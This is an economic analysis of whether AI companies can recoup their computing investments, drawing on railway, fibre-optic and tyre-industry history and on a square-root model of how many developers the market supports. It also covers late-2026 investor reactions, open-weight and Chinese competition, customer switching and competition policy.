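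Promoters made these forecasts by hiring people to count the passengers and goods travelling by road, then multiplying the result to allow for the new journeys that railways would create. They promised returns of about 10% a year. Such forecasts had worked for an earlier wave of railways in the 1830s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko has shown that investors in those railways did well in the end because more passengers came than expected. In *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010), he argues that investors in the 1840s could have worked out from published figures that demand would not support all the new lines, and that they ignored the evidence for years.

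Gareth Campbell and John Turner, economic historians at Queen's University Belfast, judge the investors less harshly. Their paper *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (2012) uses shareholder records to argue that inexperienced investors did not drive the boom and that many buyers knew business well. Their work on share prices suggests that investors valued the dividends of 1845 sensibly but did not foresee how much competition from new lines would reduce them. Both accounts could be true, since an experienced investor can value current profits correctly and still overlook how much railway all the companies together plan to build.

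Shareholders lost the most, among them Charlotte Brontë, who held shares in one of George Hudson's companies. Hudson, the most powerful railway promoter, lost his position in 1849 after shareholders discovered that he had paid dividends out of money raised for construction. Most of the railways survived. Larger companies absorbed smaller ones, and the original shareholders often ended up with stakes in a merged company that paid much lower dividends. Passengers gained a national network and made about 73 million journeys in 1850, roughly three times as many as in 1843. Trains still run on much of the track laid in those years.

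### America's fibre-optic cables in the 1990s

Congress opened the American telecoms market to more competition in 1996. Over the next five years companies invested more than $500 billion in cables, switches and wireless networks, and borrowed much of the money.

They justified the spending with a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. WorldCom, a telecoms company that carried much of that traffic, promoted the figure, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic was doubling about once a year. Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year and about 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles annually.

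Engineers made the surplus of fibre-optic cable worse by learning to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned. By 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre they had laid, and the price of long-distance capacity had collapsed.

Lenders and shareholders lost most of the money they had put into the companies that failed. WorldCom, which had also hidden billions of dollars of costs, went bankrupt in July 2002, then the largest bankruptcy in American history. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, failed that January with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million. Verizon bought what remained of WorldCom in 2006. These buyers could charge low prices and still make money because they had paid so little for the cables. Internet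 users gained most of all, and services such as online video grew by using capacity that earlier investors had paid for.

### Chips age faster than track

If AI companies have built too much, the next owners of their assets will inherit less than those who took over after earlier building booms. Railway cuttings and buried cables can still be used if demand arrives years late. Three idle years take up 6% of the working life of an asset that lasts 50 years, but 60% of the life of a chip that lasts five. Cloud companies have mostly spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, but the investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that newer chips make old ones uncompetitive in two or three.

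The estimate of a chip's useful life can determine whether its owner expects a profit or a loss. Suppose a chip costs 100, earns 30 a year in rent and takes 8 a year to power and maintain. If it lasts six years, the purchase cost comes to about 17 a year, and the owner makes about 5 a year. If it lasts three, the purchase cost comes to about 33 a year, and the owner loses about 11 a year. A chip can keep earning a lower rent after a better one appears, as long as that rent covers the electricity. Old chips lose their value quickly only if enough new ones are available to replace them.

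AI spending also pays for data centre buildings and power connections, which can serve several generations of chips. Anthropic has committed to a 20-year lease on about 401 megawatts of capacity at a site in Kentucky, capefearadvisors reports. About half of Anthropic's commitments fall after 2030, when most of the chips running in 2026 will be near the end of their accounting lives. If demand for AI falls, a buyer could use the power connection for something else, though a site in Kentucky is less flexible than a cable between two cities.

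Because chips have short lives, a surplus of them would shrink within a few years as the older ones became too expensive to run, whereas surplus railway lines competed with each other for generations. Prices could therefore recover faster, though the original investors would have lost their money by then.

Demand is the other large difference from the fibre boom. Telecoms companies had cables that nobody was using, while AI companies in 2026 were paying extra for capacity at short notice and waiting for data centres to open. Anthropic paid "significantly more" for short-notice capacity than for long-term capacity. A seller with many idle machines couldn't have charged that much more. A glut could still come, because companies ordered much of the capacity for the late 2020s in response to the 2026 shortage.

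The railways are a more worrying comparison, because people did use them. Passenger numbers tripled, but shareholders still lost money because revenue per mile fell as competing lines opened. AI companies could likewise keep every chip busy and still fail to repay investors if competition pushed prices low enough. Some of the demand in 2026 also came from free users and from start-ups spending their investors' money, so busy chips are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they seem.

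Google, Amazon and Microsoft are in a stronger position than the fibre companies were, because they are highly profitable and could absorb a bad investment in data centres. Oracle, a software and cloud company, has borrowed heavily to fulfil a computing contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion, which puts its lenders in much the same position as those who lent to the fibre company Global Crossing.

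### How investors responded in late 2026

Investors became more cautious in the autumn. The Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on October 6 and had fallen 7.8% by October 30. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% in a day after it reported its results. *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. On December 4, after a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive and reports that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, Nvidia's shares fell 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%.

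OpenAI first asked investors for $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the amount to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reports that some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. By November 6 the company had raised about $11 billion, according to 虎嗅, enough to cover about three months of its expected cash use in 2026, and it extended the deadline. Investors from the United Arab Emirates were likely to be the largest backers, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease computing there, so part of the money may return to the region as rent.

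Anthropic had no such trouble. On November 17 it planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Two days later it went public, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, worth about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Including a private sale at the same time, it raised nearly $120 billion, about 1.7 times the commitments due in its first year. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but by December 4 they were 45% above it, Forlini reports.

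Investors were therefore still willing to invest in AI companies but had begun to distinguish between them. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's share sale, because buyers could now compare the two companies' accounts. Two others thought OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's difficulties also raised costs for its suppliers. On December 4 the price of insurance against an Oracle default reached a record, and yields on several of Oracle's bonds rose to new highs. Oracle has said it already has all the money it needs for the OpenAI contract. In August Nvidia had announced a $500 billion plan to finance AI infrastructure with six Wall Street firms, but none of the money had been invested by November 19. If suppliers have to pay more to borrow, they will charge more for computing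 or build less of it. Either would make it harder for OpenAI to reach the revenue its suppliers are counting on.

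## How many AI companies the market can support

To pay for the computing they have ordered, AI companies must keep selling their models for much more than the models cost to run. A company can do that for long only if it has few rivals or its customers don't see rivals' products as good substitutes. Economists have two main explanations for why new industries often start with hundreds of companies and end with a handful.

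### Why most tyre makers disappeared

The United States had 157 makers of car tyres in 1917. Another 249 companies entered the business over the next five years, and the number of makers peaked at 278 in 1922. It fell to 122 by 1929, although tyre output was growing strongly, and to 49 by 1950. Buenstorf and Klepper's *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* takes these counts mainly from an annual trade directory.

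The economist Steven Klepper attributed such shakeouts to the greater profit that larger companies make from research. Suppose $100,000 of research cuts the cost of making a tyre by $1. A company that makes a million tyres a year gains $900,000 from it, while one that makes 50,000 loses $50,000. Larger companies therefore do more research, make tyres more cheaply and expand, which pushes the price down until smaller companies can't cover their costs. New companies stop entering the market once even the most capable of them would lose money at the current price.

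In Klepper's model, every company can copy last year's improvements for free. Small companies still disappear, because by then the large ones have made new improvements. AI companies also copy each other's methods quickly, but if the model applies to them, copying alone wouldn't keep small developers in business.

The history of the tyre industry fits the theory. *The Making of an Oligopoly* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) found that tyre companies survived longer if they were larger or had entered earlier. More than 56% of the companies that entered between 1917 and 1922 lasted less than five years, and by 1931 four companies had 79% of the market. *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) also studied sharp shakeouts in cars, televisions and penicillin.

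The rush of newcomers after 1917 coincided with the spread of the cord tyre, which lasted longer and burst less often than earlier tyres. Cord tyres grew from 10% of sales in 1917 to nearly half in 1922 and almost all by 1925. Buenstorf and Klepper argue that the cord tyre gave newcomers an opening but also gave the leading firms more reason to do research, since they had the most customers to convert.

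AI may still be at the stage the tyre industry had reached before 1922, when the number of companies was still growing. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) counted 43 developers with models on sale through the marketplace OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. The number of companies hosting models grew from 27 to 90. Most of the new developers released open-weight models.

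### Why a larger market may hold no more companies

Klepper's account explains who survives. A simple model, common in economics textbooks, gives a rough idea of how many do.

Suppose customers spend *S* a year on AI, whatever the price. *N* companies each pay a fixed cost *F* every year for development, have the same running cost per token, and decide how much to sell. Selling more lowers the price for everyone. A company with few rivals bears much of the resulting loss in revenue itself, so it limits how much it sells. The price settles at *N* ÷ (*N* − 1) times the running cost, which is twice the running cost with two sellers and 1.5 times with three. Each company's gross margin is then 1 ÷ *N* and its revenue is *S* ÷ *N*, so its gross profit is *S* ÷ *N*².

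Companies keep entering as long as that gross profit covers *F*, so the number that survive is the square root of *S* ÷ *F*, rounded down. If sales are $100 billion and development costs $10 billion, the square root of 10 is about 3.2, so the market supports three companies. A fourth would cut each company's gross profit to $6.25 billion, which is less than the development cost.

| Total sales a year | Development cost per company | Companies that survive | Gross profit of each | Left after development |
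|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $400 billion | $10 billion | 6 | $11.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| $400 billion | $40 billion | 3 | $44.4 billion | $4.4 billion |
| $159 billion | $10 billion | 3 | $17.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

If development cost stays at $10 billion, a market four times as large can support twice as many companies. But if the cost is always a tenth of total sales, three companies survive no matter how large the market grows.

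The surviving companies in the first three rows make almost no profit. In the first row, three companies share the whole market and have a gross margin of 33%, but together they keep only about 3% of sales after paying for development. Having few companies in a market therefore doesn't guarantee high profits. The companies in the last row make more because the market is slightly too small for a fourth company, so the three already in it keep the surplus until the market grows a little more.

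The economist John Sutton explained why development costs might rise with sales. Where customers care about quality, a company can take business from its rivals by spending more on research or advertising, and a larger market makes more of this spending worthwhile. The cost of staying in the market therefore depends on what rivals spend. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) compared twenty food and drink markets in six countries. In markets such as salt, where a producer can do little to make its product more attractive, larger markets had room for more companies. Where companies competed through advertising, a few leaders could keep a large share even in the biggest countries.

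The number of companies the market can support also depends on how fiercely they compete on price. If customers regard two models as identical and the companies try to undercut each other, the price falls to the cost of running the models. Neither company then earns anything towards development, so the market can't support even two. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, thought that competition in AI was close to this in late 2024 because the best models were so similar. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the top model had only a 58% chance of beating the fourth.

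### How many the model would allow in AI

Korinek and Vipra argue that as leading models become more expensive to develop, the number of companies that a market of a given size can support shrinks quickly. But the market is also growing, and they leave open whether it will grow faster than development costs.

So far sales have grown faster than research costs. In 2025 OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research alone, more than the $17.7 billion combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. By the square-root rule, a market of that size couldn't support even one developer spending that much. In November 2026 the two companies' combined run-rate revenue was about $131 billion. Anthropic's research cost about $9.7 billion in the first half of the year, or $19 billion at an annual rate, and at that cost the larger market would support two companies.

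The number of companies the market can support depends on which company's spending the estimate uses. If OpenAI's other costs took the same share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2025, it was spending about $49 billion a year on research. At that level of spending, the market would support only one company. Including the sales of Google and others would raise both estimates, but supporting three companies at Anthropic's level of spending would take about $175 billion in sales a year.

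*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three major providers to businesses. Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies also develop large models. That is more companies than the market can support under the rule, which is consistent with the industry's large losses. But the rule is crude because it assumes identical companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI clearly differ.

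### Three other markets with few sellers

A few large companies dominate cloud computing, memory chips and web search, but their profits have differed greatly.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together receive roughly 60% of the world's spending on cloud computing. In 2024 Amazon's cloud business made an operating profit of $39.8 billion on sales of $107.6 billion, a margin of 37%. Google's cloud business, the smallest of the three, lost $5.6 billion in 2020 and had its first profitable quarter only in 2023. Cloud customers rarely change supplier, because they would have to move their data, rewrite software that relies on one supplier's tools and retrain staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of customers switched each year.

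Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make more than 90% of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Several competitors failed, including Qimonda in 2009 and Elpida in 2012, but consolidation didn't end the losses. In 2023 Samsung's chip division lost about 15 trillion won (roughly $11 billion), SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, and Micron had a net loss of $5.8 billion in its financial year. One maker's chips can usually replace another's, so buyers look for the lowest price, and a maker that has already paid for a factory keeps producing as long as the price covers materials and power. In 2024 SK Hynix made a record profit because of demand from AI companies.

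Google handles about 90% of web searches, and the division that contains its search business had an operating margin of about 40% in 2024. Anyone can switch search engines in seconds, for free, but few people do. Google spent $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on other companies' phones and browsers. In August 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

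Memory chips and cloud computing have about the same number of main sellers, and their profits differ mostly because of how easily buyers can replace one seller with another. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the economist Carl Shapiro, who wrote in 2019 that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, partly because companies can also win market share by being efficient.

AI companies have all these kinds of customers. Developers who send simple requests through an API resemble buyers of memory chips, and businesses that have built their procedures around one model resemble cloud customers. People who open ChatGPT out of habit behave much like Google users but bring in far less advertising revenue.

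### Advantages that could last

The cost of developing models is the strongest reason to expect few leading developers. An AI company must keep paying for new models, whereas a cloud company can keep earning from data centres it built years ago.

Distribution also favours large companies. ChatGPT gives OpenAI a huge audience, and Sacra notes that Google can build Gemini into its search engine, office software, Android phones and Chrome browser. OpenAI is trying to reach more businesses through other companies. 虎嗅 reports that OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's cloud marketplace in November 2026, and that in December Salesforce, a maker of business software, agreed to offer it to all its developers and office staff.

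Customers could be slower to leave an AI company once its model is integrated into their work. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a business that changes models has to rebuild several things, including stored conversations, collections of prompts, the tests it uses to check a model's work, and the credentials and access rules that connect the model to its other software. Common standards reduce this work. For example, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol is a standard way of connecting tools to AI systems that other companies' models can also use. A business that changes models can keep its tools but may have to set up their permissions again.

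Korinek and Vipra describe another possible advantage, an "intelligence feedback loop". A company with a better model can use it to develop the next one faster, so its lead could grow with each generation. AI companies do use their models this way. According to 虎嗅, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at list prices, 62% more than in September. But the loop hasn't given any company a secure lead. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad set of tests in September, and 19 days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which was about as good as Fable 5.1 on most tasks and much cheaper. Rivals can also rent each other's public models for research, so the loop would favour one company more strongly if it kept its best model to itself.

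The market for AI models has so far become less concentrated. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal companies score 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%, and the combined share of the four largest companies fell from about 95% to 81%.

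The paper classes a score of 2,086 as "moderately concentrated". That was correct until 2023, when American competition authorities lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800. The paper's market shares, which include 34% for OpenAI and 13% for DeepSeek, also probably measure use rather than revenue. If they measured revenue, OpenAI's sales would imply that DeepSeek earned about $2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is hard to believe at its prices. By revenue, the market is probably more concentrated than the score suggests.

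### Open-weight and Chinese competitors

Open-weight models could keep profits low even if only a few companies remain at the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores.

Two studies of OpenRouter give similar estimates of these models' share of use but disagree about its trend. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that their share of tokens had grown steadily to about a third by late 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that it had stayed below 30% and had been falling since August. OpenRouter has more reason than Demirer and colleagues to present its market as lively and varied.

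Chinese open-weight models' share of weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13%. No developer dominated open-weight use for long. DeepSeek's models supplied more than half of it at the start of the period, but by the end no single model had more than a quarter.

Cheap open models have a much smaller share of revenue than of tokens. If they produce 30% of tokens at a tenth of the price of other models, they bring in only about 4% of the money. Closed models therefore still account for nearly all the revenue, but their makers have to charge less than they could if the cheap models didn't exist.

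The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts that this pressure is strongest in the middle of the market. In its model, customers who gain little from AI move to the cheap open model, and those who gain the most stay with the premium one. The closed company does best by cutting prices for customers in between, who might otherwise leave or split their work between the two. Prices in 2026 roughly fit this pattern. OpenAI's July cuts applied to two of its cheaper models, while Anthropic's most expensive public model in October, Fable 5.1, cost $50 per million output tokens, five times as much as Sonnet 5.5.

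Premium prices are under pressure too, mostly from other American companies. According to 虎嗅, GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's test results at 40% of the cost per task. Opus 5.5 arrived less than three weeks later at 40% of Fable 5.1's token price. On October 13 Google released Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's price. Each company undercut the others by releasing a new model, without announcing a price war.

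Price cuts are unlikely to pay for themselves quickly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one host cuts the price of a model by 10%, its sales of that model rise by only a little over 10% in the short run. Revenue stays about the same and profit falls. This response is surprisingly small, since the hosts sell the same model and customers could switch at once. But the estimate is based on day-to-day price changes, and customers can respond much more over a longer period. For example, other hosts took most of Zhipu's sales of GLM 5.3 Flash within 20 days.

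Some businesses have already stopped using closed models. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Worries about sending data to China apply less to open-weight models, because companies outside China can run them. Kimi K3, for example, is a very large model that Moonshot released in July 2026. Sacra reports that the American host Fireworks offers it on computers in the United States, without keeping customers' data.

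A company earns little from a model that 25 others also sell, so the developers of these models could run short of money. The pressure could then ease, because the models they had already released would gradually fall behind. But many of the developers have rich backers or other income. Korinek and Vipra list Alibaba and Tencent among Moonshot's investors, and explain that Meta could give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising.

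### How often customers switch

Studies of OpenRouter show that customers switch between models quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model usually held first place for only a few months in 2025, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point that year. The ten most used models in December had accounted for only 20% of use four months earlier.

Most businesses still rely on one model at a time. Using records from Microsoft's cloud as well, Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of these firms put more than 90% of their use on a single model, and the researchers conclude that the firms were mainly experimenting. This reliance on one model gives sellers little protection, because a business that regularly tests other models knows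 when a better one appears and can then move nearly all its work at once.

Customers don't treat all models as substitutes, however. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier version of the same research, found that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the previous Sonnet fell but use of rivals' models did not clearly change. Sonnet remained popular even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than half as much for input and did better on a test of programming. Fradkin suggests that the tests may miss qualities that programmers care about, or that some coding tools work better with Claude. Differences like these let a company charge more than its running cost even when it doesn't have the best model.

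Sevilla and colleagues expect companies to develop such niches, and point to Anthropic's focus on programming and Google's on science. Aubakirova and colleagues found a related pattern, in which some early users of a model kept using it far longer than people who started later. The model was apparently the first to do a particular job well for those early users.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market. In April 2025 its customers were spending about $200,000 a day, or roughly $75 million a year. They are mostly developers who chose a service that makes it easy to switch between models, and OpenRouter's data leaves out the ChatGPT app and large contracts made directly with AI companies.

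OpenAI's sales on OpenRouter swung sharply in late 2026. About two weeks after its release in September, GPT-6 Astra accounted for 23.9% of estimated spending there. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had only 5.9% at the same age, in the week to December 3, 虎嗅 reports. Opus 5.5 reached 33.4% in its fourth week. OpenAI's total share probably fell less than the shares of these single models, because customers could choose the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol or stay with an older model. The company's run-rate revenue was flat over October and November, so subscriptions and direct contracts seem to have held up much better than sales on OpenRouter.

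Anthropic depends on larger customers. No single one supplied more than 10% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, but the five largest together paid it about $3.6 billion in the third quarter. Losing all five would have cancelled two-thirds of that quarter's growth. The rest of its revenue is spread more widely. 虎嗅 counts more than 1,900 customers that each paid it over $1 million in the year to September, including about 250 that paid over $10 million.

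Large customers can have reasons to leave an AI company that have little to do with price or quality. Cursor, a coding tool that reportedly once paid all its revenue to Anthropic, now belongs to Elon Musk, whose company develops the competing Grok models.

### Rivals that can pay from other profits

Alphabet, Google's parent, made an operating profit of $112 billion in 2024, more than five times OpenAI's operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025. Google can therefore keep developing models through years of losses that would force an independent company to find new investors or close.

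In the square-root model, suppose three independent companies share sales of $100 billion and each spends $10 billion on development. If a company with other income enters, each of the four has a gross profit of $6.25 billion and loses $3.75 billion a year. The newcomer can cover that loss indefinitely from its other income. When one of the independents gives up, the other two make a small profit again, and the newcomer has taken a place in the market without being more efficient than any of them.

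Google has good reasons to accept such losses. If people take their questions to chatbots instead of its search engine, it could lose far more in advertising revenue than it spends on Gemini. It also designs its own AI chips, which Sacra thinks can make its models cheaper to run. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026.

Even so, Google can't spend without limit. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June 2026 that Google planned to raise $80 billion to expand its AI business, so its existing profits weren't going to cover everything it wanted to build. Its shareholders can also object to the spending. Google also owns part of Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing, so if Gemini drove Anthropic out of business, Google would lose an investment and one of its largest customers.

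Axios thought a winner-take-all market was unlikely because large investors would in effect own shares in all the leading AI companies. This suggests that several companies will keep raising money, but it doesn't make their products profitable. If investors keep funding every competitor, prices are likely to stay lower for longer.

### What competition authorities worry about

One of the two main risks to competition that Korinek and Vipra identify is that the market tips, as several internet markets did after years of losses, and leaves one or two survivors able to charge high prices. Scale, user data and people's reluctance to change services all make this more likely. User data may help the leader less than it appears to, however, because each additional piece tends to add less than the one before.

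The other risk is vertical integration, where one company controls several stages of production. Google makes chips, runs a cloud business, develops models and sells the software that uses them. Such a company could withhold something its competitors need, or give its own products better terms. *The Inference Bottleneck* studies the case of a model developer that also sells applications. The developer can harm rival applications without raising the price it charges them, for example by giving them slower service or later access to new models.

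Application companies have some protection if they can switch suppliers, as Spellbook did when Anthropic entered its market. OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor, then reversed the decision on December 2, 2026, while its own revenue was flat. *The Inference Bottleneck* notes that software for routing requests between models may make switching easier over time.

Competition authorities have investigated more AI partnerships than they have blocked. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in January 2024 into the ties of Microsoft, Amazon and Google to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that July American, British and European authorities issued a joint statement of concern. Britain's authority later reviewed the same partnerships and decided against full merger investigations. The judge in the American search case went further in September 2025, barring Google from making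 exclusive distribution deals for its search engine or its Gemini app.

Companies have also found ways to combine without a formal merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think an important reason for these deals was that the developers realised the market could support only a few companies.

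Their proposed remedies include common standards for APIs, equal access to models for competing applications, and stronger powers to block acquisitions in advance. The first two would make it easier for customers to switch, which would reduce the profits of the surviving companies. Blocking acquisitions is harder to judge. A merger between two large developers could raise prices, as Uber's sale to Grab did in Singapore. But if customers' spending can't cover both companies' research, blocking the merger would preserve competition only while investors were willing to cover the losses.
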